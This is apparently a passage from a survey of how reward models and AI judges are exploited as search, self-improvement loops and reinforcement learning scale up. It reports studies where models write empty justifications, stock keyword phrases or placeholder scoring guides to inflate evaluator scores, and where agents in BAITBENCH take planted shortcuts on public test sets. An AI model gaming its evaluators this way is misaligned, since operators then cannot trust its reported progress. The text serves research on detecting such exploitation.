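When errors are rare, v must be much larger than their variance. A shared error of 12 on one answer in a thousand has a variance of only 0.14, yet v must be about 10 for the bound to hold. An operator who estimated the variance from a few hundred typical answers and put it into the formula would be falsely reassured.

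### The panel's scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic can find the shared error in the panel's scores without further assumptions. The proof works with any feature h of an answer that averages zero over the candidates, such as how confident the answer sounds compared with the others. Adding h to the answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves each judge's score unchanged.

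If every judge gives confident answers higher scores, confidence may make answers better, or the judges may share a bias. The scores fit both explanations equally well. The swapped labels in the previous section showed the same ambiguity with a single evaluator, and adding more judges doesn't remove it. Resolving it requires evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about the judges' errors.

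### What happened with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab ran several audits with searches of up to 32 candidates. In the largest, two small language models wrote answers to 200 test prompts. The selecting panels came from five reward models in three families (DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral), and a held-out reward model based on Llama-3-8B stood in for true quality. At N = 32, in calibrated score units:

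| Model writing the answers | Judges | Effective number | Overstatement | Shortfall from the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 1 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 4 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 1.0 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Using four judges instead of one reduced the overstatement by a third to nearly a half, but the chosen answers improved much less. The comparison is only descriptive because it covers a single four-judge panel.

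A smaller audit on 120 prompts measured the errors as the search widened. With one judge, the largest error among the candidates averaged 0.23 at N = 2 and 1.16 at N = 32. Averaging two judges' scores lowered these averages only to 0.17 and 1.02. The fitted error correlation between the two judges was about 0.65.

A third audit used grade-school maths problems with exact answers. The researchers tried all 31 possible panels of the five reward models. On average, the five-judge panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). But selection was poor throughout. At N = 32, the panel average picked a correct answer for 12 of the 120 test problems, although 44 had at least one correct candidate.

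Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the panel average raised the number of correct choices from 12 to 13, a difference well within chance. Afrin and Shihab also used disagreement to choose a model's training prompts. Over three training runs, the model's score from a held-out judge was 0.023 higher than with randomly chosen prompts, but the interval, −0.023 to 0.069, includes zero.

The audits don't report how disagreement among real judges changed with N, so they can't show whether such a change would have warned of a decline in selection quality.

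### When the held-out judge is noisy

A held-out judge also makes mistakes. If they are unrelated to the selecting judge's mistakes, they average out over many prompts and don't distort the gap curve. They still distort estimates of shared error, because measuring each panel judge against the held-out judge subtracts the same mistake from all of them. The held-out judge's noise then looks like an error that the whole panel shares.

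The distortion can be large. Suppose four judges have independent errors and are measured against a reference judge that is exactly as noisy as each of them. Their measured errors will have a correlation of 0.5, which gives an effective number of 1.6 judges instead of 4. The figures for the four-judge panels above are almost the same and also relied on a learned reference judge, so they are poor evidence of how much error the reward models share.

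Two reference signals can remove the distortion. Each is subtracted from the panel's average score, and the covariance of the two sets of differences is computed over many answers to the same prompts. This covariance estimates the panel's error variance if the references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's. Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in a simulation where the true variance was 0.625. One reference with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.63, while two such references gave 0.62.

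Two similar language models are unlikely to meet this condition. In the earlier example of five judges with a correlation of 0.6, if both references contain the same shared error as the panel, the calculation gives 0.08 instead of 0.68 because it misses that error completely. References that work differently, such as an exact answer checker and a language-model judge, are a better pair.

Real reference judges may not agree on what a good answer is. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores from a Llama reward model and a Mistral one had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school maths and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that scored higher with one model tended to score lower with the other. They also derived a formal guarantee based on two references, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be useful in any of 855 settings. They estimate that a useful version would need about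 100,000 pairs.

### Early successes with panels

Panels looked more promising in the first experiments. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) followed Gao and colleagues in treating a larger reward model as the truth. They trained five small reward models on the same data, with different random seeds, and searched up to 12,500 candidates. In one version, they made 25% of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people.

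They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With the lowest score or the penalty, true quality didn't decline at any N they tested. The plain average also avoided a decline when the labels were clean, but not when they were noisy. This is what the theory predicts if the harmful errors differ between judges. In the example with trick answers, taking the lowest score would reject an answer that fooled three of the five judges, but not one that fooled all five.

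Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and found more limited benefits. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one of them selected answers by best-of-N, the others scored those answers lower than it did.

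In an early measurement of the held-out-judge gap, the gap was much larger when the held-out judge came from a different pretraining run than the judge used for selection. Judges from the same run also overrated the winners, so they would make the selection look safer than it was. Using larger reward models didn't remove the effect.

Disagreement also grew under optimisation. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, an earlier version of this work, found that best-of-N tends to select answers on which reward models are more likely to disagree. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the trained model's answers became less similar, especially when the training allowed large changes to the model. These findings don't show that disagreement rises before quality falls.

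Panels of judges from different pretraining runs did better than panels from a single run, but some errors persisted with both. Models that had learned to write factually consistent summaries made them too short, while those rewarded for summary quality made them too long. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the judges on a panel rewarded these errors, so combining their scores didn't help.

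### Mixed panels under stronger optimisation

Would judges from different companies be harder to fool? In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school maths without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" At first this worked nearly as well as training with an answer key, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%.

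When the researchers trained for much longer with the model as its own evaluator, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to write empty justifications, such as calling its answer "the only logical conclusion".

They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed as the panel's reward rose. The model had found kinds of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answers were wrong. However, giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of training prompts kept accuracy stable, and with 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

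Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a theorem that fits this result. Suppose the judges are random draws from some population, such as repeated training runs of a reward model. As the panel grows, a model optimised against its average approaches one optimised against the population's average judge. The difference in true quality between the two models shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n judges, so four times as many judges halve it. The limit is the ideal model if the average judge is right, but if the whole population overrates confident answers, the model learns to sound confident however large the panel is.

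Requiring unanimity doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Qwen3 model on maths answers graded by a panel that accepted an answer only if its Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all did. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the model's accuracy didn't change. For a larger Qwen3 judge that wasn't used in training, the share rose from 56% to 85%, so an operator relying on that judge would have seen apparent progress. The judge came from the same family as one of the panel's judges, which may have made it easier to fool.

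Zhou found a similar gap in best-of-N, without any training. A small Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. At N = 1, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points above the share of programs that passed hidden unit tests. At N = 16 the gap was 59 points, although the pass rate barely moved, from 27% to 29%. The evaluator was useless rather than exploited, since quality didn't fall, but only the unit tests showed that the apparent gains weren't real.

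### How often different models make the same mistakes

Measurements on large collections of models confirm that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

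*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Better methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

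Some of this shared error may come from the labels. Kohli labeled each item with the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. A wrong label makes every accurate judge appear to err on the same item, just as a noisy reference judge does.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared newer models on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences:

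| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

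The judges came from three different companies, but their opinions weren't independent. Label errors could again explain part of the correlation, because judges this accurate make few real mistakes to compare. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on 4% of pairs, the measured correlation would be 0.46 even though the judges' real mistakes were uncorrelated.

The effective number is also a poor guide to accuracy. The open-weight panel had twice the effective number of the GPT, Claude and Grok panel, but its majority vote was right far less often. Mixing the two kinds of model gave the most independent evidence, since the average correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07. But the weaker judges lowered the average accuracy, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest models.

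A low average correlation doesn't make a panel safe to search against either. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions got worse. The correlation can also be low when all the judges share a rare error. In the example where the trick answer fools all five judges, their error correlation is only about 0.13, lower than in any row of the table above. A sample of 200 candidates has an 82% chance of containing no trick answer, in which case the measured correlation would be about zero.

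### Making a judge more independent

Changing how a judge works can help more than switching to one from another company. In Zhou's maths experiments, a Qwen3 judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when instructed to recompute each solution, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. With the second method, a wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers accepted can't exceed the judge's own error rate.

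The judge must be able to solve the problem, though. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first on the programming task, the gap at N = 16 fell from 38 to 23 points. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most open-ended writing.

*JuryProbe* (2026) looks for conditions in which judges tend to accept the same false factual claims, and checks those claims against outside evidence even when the panel agrees.

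## Tree search and other adaptive search

In best-of-N, the evaluator scores only finished answers, so its mistakes can't affect which candidates the model writes. Other systems use the evaluator to score partial solutions. They continue the ones that score well and drop the rest, so a scoring mistake at line two can rule out every correct solution.

The evaluator in these systems is often a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. It can also be an outcome value model, which estimates how likely an unfinished solution is to end in the right answer.

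### Scoring unfinished answers

Beam search works on a fixed number of unfinished solutions, or paths, at once:

1. The model writes several possible first steps.
2. The evaluator scores them, and the search keeps the few with the highest scores.
3. The model writes several continuations of each path it kept.
4. The search repeats steps 2 and 3 until the kept paths are complete.
5. The evaluator picks one of the finished answers.

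Monte Carlo tree search stores the paths as a tree and returns to it many times. Each round has four phases:

1. **Select.** Follow promising branches from the root to a path that can still grow.
2. **Expand.** Have the model write one or more next steps.
3. **Roll out.** Have the model finish the solution from there.
4. **Back up.** Score the result, then update the average score and visit count of every branch on the way back to the root.

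Some versions skip the rollout and score the unfinished path directly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, give a common rule for the first phase, which picks the branch with the highest

average score + c × √(log(visits to parent) / (visits to branch + 1)).

The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. Suppose a parent has 20 visits and c = 1. A branch with an average score of 0.7 and 15 visits gets 1.13, while a branch with an average of 0.5 and 4 visits gets 1.27, so the search explores the second branch despite its lower average. Beam search, by contrast, can't return to a path it has dropped.

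### Which quantities count as breadth

Breadth in beam search includes at least the number of paths kept and the number of candidates compared at each step. The same "width" can give different numbers of candidates. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), a width of 4 gives 16 candidates per step, because each path gets four continuations. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), it gives 24. For Monte Carlo tree search, the main quantities are the number of rounds, or rollouts, and the number of continuations per path.

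The number of steps matters too, because the search uses the evaluator to select candidates at every step. Suppose one candidate step in a thousand is a trick that the evaluator badly overrates. If one full answer in a thousand contained such a trick, best-of-64 with a single score per answer would encounter one about 6% of the time. A beam search that compares 64 candidates at each of ten steps would encounter one 47% of the time. If the trick keeps earning high scores as the solution grows, its continuations can soon fill the beam.

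### Why one labelled pool is no longer enough

The labelled-pool method for best-of-N relies on independent candidates, which make any 16 of the 256 answers in a pool a fair sample of what a search over 16 would have produced. In beam search, the candidates are no longer independent after the first step. A search that kept four paths never generated continuations of the fifth, so we can't tell from its records what a search that kept eight would have found.

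An operator therefore has to rerun the search at each width, with several random seeds, and check the answers it returns. Testing a new evaluator also requires new runs, because it would keep different paths. The pool method still works for the first step, where all candidates are independent draws.

Testing different numbers of rounds doesn't always require separate searches. The first 50 rounds of a 200-round Monte Carlo tree search are the same as a 50-round search if no setting depends on the planned total. Saving the current best answer after each round therefore gives the whole curve for that run. Because all the points on the curve come from the same run, it still needs to be averaged over many problems and seeds.

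### From an advantage at one sample to a deficit at 32

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently. They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on grade-school (GSM8K) and competition (MATH) problems. They guided the search with two kinds of evaluator: outcome value models, trained only on whether final answers were right, and process reward models, trained on a public dataset with labels for each step.

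They measured coverage (pass@N), the share of problems with at least one correct solution. "Sample size" meant the number of complete solutions, and the search compared eight candidates per step for each path it kept.

With one solution per grade-school problem, search guided by process reward models led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points. It had fallen behind by the time there were 16 solutions, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the competition problems, search guided by outcome value models also started well ahead, but repeated sampling overtook it at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

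The early lead came partly from extra compute, since the search generates eight candidates at every step to return one solution. The later deficit is more striking because the search was still generating far more text.

The next table shows how far guided search leads or trails in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath. Level 5 is the hardest. In the last two columns, training excluded the level used for testing.

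| Evaluator and sample size | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4, unfamiliar | Level 5, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

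For the outcome value model, the deficit at 32 was clearly larger on unfamiliar problems, while for the process reward model it changed by only 1 to 2 points. The process reward model did worse overall, and Yu, Li and Wang suspect this was partly because its training data had noisy and missing labels.

To find the cause, they examined failed searches that used outcome value models and kept 8 of 64 candidate paths. They had the language model finish each unfinished path 4 times on grade-school problems and 16 times on the others, and counted the path as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. Between 77% and 89% of failures were selection failures, in which the search had valid paths at some step but kept none of them. In the rest, the model had written no valid path at some step. Selection failed most often when few of the candidates were valid.

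### Why this doesn't establish exploitation

An evaluator can improve the average answer and still reduce coverage. Suppose a language model solves each problem 30% of the time. On 70% of problems, the evaluator prefers an approach that works, and on the other 30% it prefers one that fails. Guided search commits all its paths to the preferred approach. The share of problems with at least one correct solution is then:

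| Solutions returned | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 30% | 51% | 76% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Guided search | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

This hypothetical evaluator reproduces the pattern in which search starts ahead of repeated sampling and later falls behind. A user who receives only one answer is still much better off with the evaluator, because 70% accuracy is more than twice the model's own. The search falls behind because all its paths commit to the same choice, while repeated sampling tries different ones.

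Coverage is the right measure when an exact checker can test every returned solution, as with formal proofs. It doesn't measure what someone gets from a system that returns a single answer. Yu, Li and Wang say they studied coverage, not the accuracy of a final choice.

The same explanation fits two of their other results, although these look more like exploitation. Adding candidates while still keeping eight paths sometimes reduced coverage. In the invented example, coverage is 94% when all 8 candidates are kept, and 70% when the 8 that the evaluator scores highest are kept from a very large set.

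They also sampled paths at random, weighted by score. At the highest setting the sampling was close to uniform, yet it kept a valid path more often than the strict ranking did, by 6.1 percentage points on competition problems and 11.2 on each of the unfamiliar sets. That could mean the ranking was bad, or only that its top choices were too alike.

### Separating pruned good paths from highly scored bad ones

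The two explanations differ in what they predict for the average path. If the search is merely losing variety, the paths it keeps should still be better than the average candidate. If it is exploiting the evaluator, they should get worse as the number of candidates grows. An operator with an answer key can check:

1. Run the search at several widths and save every candidate path with its score, including the discarded ones.
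2. Sample kept and discarded paths from early, middle and late steps. Have the model finish each one 16 times without the evaluator, and record the fraction of correct answers as the path's success rate.
3. At each width, compare the average success rate of the kept paths with that of all candidates at the same step. This is tail excess, applied to unfinished answers.
4. Where the search failed but had discarded a good path, add one of that path's correct completions to the final set and let the evaluator choose again.

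| Kept paths, compared with all candidates | Evaluator's choice once a correct answer is available | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Correct answer | The search pruned good paths and kept too little variety |
| Better | Wrong answer | The evaluator overrates some finished answers |
| Worse, increasingly so with more candidates | Correct answer | Bad unfinished paths exploit the evaluator |
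| Worse, increasingly so with more candidates | Wrong answer | Bad paths exploit it throughout |

In the first case, keeping more paths or choosing more varied ones should help. In the last two cases, those changes only weaken the evaluator's influence, and the remedy is a better evaluator or a narrower search.

The success rate is a safer measure than a yes-or-no label for "valid". A path that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 4 of 4 attempts 81% of the time and all 16 of 16 attempts 44% of the time, so a yes-or-no label misses many weak but usable paths. The average success rate is unbiased for any number of attempts. Its main drawback is computing time. Finishing all 64 candidates at one step 16 times each requires 1,024 solutions, so step 2 uses a sample.

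### Process reward models under wider search

Process reward models seem least reliable early in a solution, when a pruning mistake does the most harm. Cinquin and colleagues measured how well one such model's scores predicted whether the final answer would be right. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier, and it was lower on problem types missing from the model's training data.

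Across 23 sets of maths problems, best-of-8 reached an average accuracy of 72.7%. Beam search reached 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. Both used more compute, and the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. When the search kept only the single best path, raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 changed accuracy from 71.6% to 71.2%, which is closer to a plateau than a decline. Pass@8 was 79.8%, so the evaluator missed many correct answers.

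*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how pruning errors accumulate. A wider search is more likely to include a path that can still succeed, but it also adds bad paths, any of which might score well by luck. This risk repeats at every step, so a search with a 2% chance per step of losing its last good path still has one after 30 steps only 55% of the time. Keeping several paths lowers this risk, because several bad candidates then have to outscore all the good ones at once.

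Their experiments don't show the decline that this analysis might suggest. Budgets of 16 and 64 mean complete solutions for best-of-N and candidates per step for guided search. Accuracy was:

| Language model and test | Best-of-16 | Guided, 16 | Best-of-64 | Guided, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 87.3% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
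| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 66.4% |

Guided search improved with the larger budget in all four rows, and also on two sets of 30 harder problems with each model. It lost to best-of-N more often at a budget of 16 than at 64, while coverage showed the opposite pattern. Joo and Klabjan also changed the pruning rule to favour high-scoring paths that differ from one another. Accuracy was then about 2 points higher on average than with plain guided search, which suggests that lost variety was part of the problem.

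Dalal and colleagues changed only the evaluator, using either a process reward model or the language model's own perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and solutions with lower perplexity scored higher. The test had 5,975 questions in ten subjects.

| Language model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
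|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The process reward model clearly helped more. The two declines with perplexity are less certain, since each is about 1.2 to 1.5 times its standard error when the widths are treated as independent.

They explain the difference with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates, 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), where Δ is the quality gap between right and wrong paths and σ is the evaluator's noise. The formula doesn't mark where search starts to do harm. It assumes exactly one correct candidate however many there are, so every added candidate is wrong. Even under that assumption, when Δ = 2.33σ and the limit is 16 candidates, the correct one would win about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. As with best-of-N, a real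 decline would need errors other than uniform normal noise, such as a preference for fluent but wrong steps.

Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 questions that the wide search got wrong and a single attempt got right. The wrong path consistently scored higher. This is weak evidence of exploitation, because a wide search selects for high scores and would probably show the same difference on questions it got right.

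One suggested warning sign that needs no labels is the margin between the top two scores, which was below 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections on one subject. Like other statistics based only on scores, the margin can't show whether either path is good.

A process reward model's training method also affects how well it handles a wider search. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested several training methods with four paths and 4, 8 or 12 continuations per path. Models trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse than those trained with the best method, and their results varied more as the search widened.

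Guided search can also beat best-of-N. In Xu and colleagues' tests on maths, programming and logic, beam search was ahead by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points on average, and Monte Carlo tree search by 1.9 to 4.3 points. The tree search generated roughly three to four times as much text as best-of-N, so best-of-N might have closed some of the gap with the same budget. Each method was tested at only one budget, so the results provide little evidence about what happens as the search grows.

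The evidence that wider search exploits process reward models is weak. Pruning losses are well documented, but final accuracy mostly rose or levelled off over the short ranges of search width that researchers tested.

### The same pattern in games and translation

Researchers found a related problem in game programs decades earlier. A chess program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works backwards, assuming each player picks the best move. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal separately showed that in some simple games, looking further ahead makes the program's judgement worse. Researchers call this lookahead pathology.

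Suppose every position offers two moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and 62% of positions are wins for the player to move. An evaluator that misjudges 10% of positions will misjudge the starting position 12% of the time after looking one move ahead, 14% after two, 16% after three and 19% after four. The error grows because the search compares noisy judgements at each level, and one false "win" can change the result. In real chess, deeper search usually helps, partly because neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. It can still hurt when a program learns its evaluator from data. Dalal and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which deeper search with learned values led to worse decisions.

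Machine translation is a clearer case of exploitation. Translation programs used beam search to look for the sentence with the highest probability under the model, so that probability was the proxy score. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reported that widening the beam improved translations at first but eventually made them worse. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) later searched exhaustively and found that for more than half of the sentences, the highest-scoring translation was empty.

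This happens because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. A good translation of 20 words, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of only 1.2%. If the model gives a 2% chance to stopping immediately, the empty translation scores higher. A narrow beam discards the empty translation at the first word, where many other options score better, so the evaluator's flaw only shows when the beam is wide enough to keep that translation until the end.

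### Loops that propose, score and keep changes

Some systems search over their own instructions or code. They propose a change, score it on a set of test tasks and keep it if the score improves. The model's weights can stay fixed. Breadth here is the number of changes tried, and each accepted change shapes the next proposals.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time. Hu and Tang measured true quality on 600 separate tasks. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements.

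A small test set lets many harmful rewrites through. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 10 points and the measured change has a standard error of 10 points, which is realistic for 16 tasks. The rewrite will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and when it does, it will appear about 5 points better on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, and the loop makes it worse by discarding every unlucky measurement.

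In the preregistered experiment, the final score overstated held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Most of this inflation came without a loss in held-out accuracy. On a question-sorting task, the smaller model's held-out accuracy rose by 13.7 points with 16 test tasks and by 24.2 with 256. On a banking task with 16 test tasks, the reported score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the noise.

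More search widened the gap between the reported and real gains without improving the real gain. After 1,000 scoring calls with 16 test tasks, GEPA, a program that evolves instructions, had a reported gain of 38.8 points on the question-sorting task and a real gain of 19.2. After 2,250 calls, the real gain was 18.5 and the overstatement had grown from about 20 points to 26.5. Hu and Tang could trace GEPA's progress from saved logs without rerunning it, because each candidate's scores were fixed once GEPA had found it.

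Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't reliably help. One rule chose a rewrite on half of the test tasks and required it to also win on the other half. With 16 tasks, its results were 1.6 points worse than the simple loop's, a difference that could be chance. Scoring only the first and current instructions on 64 unused tasks worked better as a check. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

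### When the loop learns the judge's preferences

More test tasks reduce noise, but they don't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE*, describes a contract-review system with this problem. Its language-model judge compared the system's explanations with reference explanations and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the instructions so that every explanation began with stock phrases containing those words. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding faulty clauses.

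In another case, the optimizer replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving usable scores. The flaw was in the surrounding software's error handling, which nobody had thought of as part of the evaluator. It silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Since 3 was close to the typical human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the broken version.

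Wahi proposes a warning whenever the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on held-out ones. The warning can catch changes that fit particular cases. It would probably miss the stock phrases, because the same judge scores both sets and would reward the keywords in each. Detecting them requires a different measure of quality, such as the share of faulty clauses found. Small test sets also limit the rule. Many of Wahi's held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so one case could move the pass rate by 12 to 25 points.

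### Repeatedly keeping the visible winner

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would take shortcuts in a similar loop. Seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, built prediction models for made-up data tables. They could score their work repeatedly on a public test set and were told to keep changes that improved the score. Each task had a planted shortcut that worked on the public set but not on a hidden one. In one task, the same users appeared in the training and public test data, so an agent could look up a user's past values instead of learning to predict them.

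Two AI judges classified 57.1% of the results as reward hacking, meaning the submitted solution raised the public score without achieving the task's real aim. Telling agents not to use such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. On the two tasks that measured prediction error, the median gap between hidden and public error was 1.005 for solutions labelled as hacking and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so the difference confirms that the labels are consistent but doesn't independently validate them.

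The agents also logged each attempt as "keep", "discard" or "crash". Prasad and colleagues compared runs that had the same agent, task type, task size and instructions. Runs with reward hacking tended to have more "keep" entries, with an AUC of 0.759 (95% interval 0.672 to 0.836).

This count needs no labels, but it is only associated with shortcuts. The judges could read the logs, and agents differed in how they recorded their work. A shortcut could also cause a high count rather than result from it, because it makes changes that raise the public score easier to find. An honest run with many real improvements available would also collect "keep" entries.

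## Reinforcement learning, with training steps in place of N

The search methods described so far leave the language model's weights alone. Reinforcement learning changes them, so the model itself learns which answers score well. A widely used version, GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The evaluator scores every answer.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
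4. An update makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

The next round of answers comes from the changed model.

### Exploits become more common

With best-of-N, the model keeps producing trick answers at the same rate. If one candidate in a thousand is a trick, the search has to compare about 700 candidates to return a trick half the time. Training makes the model produce trick answers more often. If each step multiplies the odds of a trick answer by 1.1 (an invented figure), then after 73 steps a user who asks for a single answer will get a trick about half the time.

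The number of training steps replaces N on the horizontal axis. KL divergence is also a common choice, but it is a poor scale for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-N. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods' curves look more alike when plotted against the proxy score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a similar result with human labellers. At the same average proxy score, best-of-N and trained models produced answers of similar quality, although the trained models had a larger KL divergence from the starting model.

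Training also changes the model's answers, and those changes show what the evaluator rewards. If the answers double in length over 200 steps, the evaluator probably favours length or something that comes with it, though this doesn't show whether the longer answers are better. Best-of-N lacks this evidence because the model is fixed, so the rise in winning scores follows from the scores of single answers and adds no information.

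### New credits that a stronger panel rejects

One way to measure exploitation is to ask how much of the model's latest progress is false. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. The evaluator marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met. Every 25 steps, the researchers ran a check on 300 test questions per subject:

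1. List the criteria that the evaluator marks as met now but didn't at the previous check.
2. Ask three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) whether the answers really meet them.
3. Divide the weight of the criteria that all three reject by the weight of the whole list.

The result is the exploitation rate. If the list has ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. One dissenting judge is enough to clear a credit, so the rate probably understates the share of wrong credits.

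| Evaluator used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker evaluator, the medical results were nearly the same for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at all three sizes.

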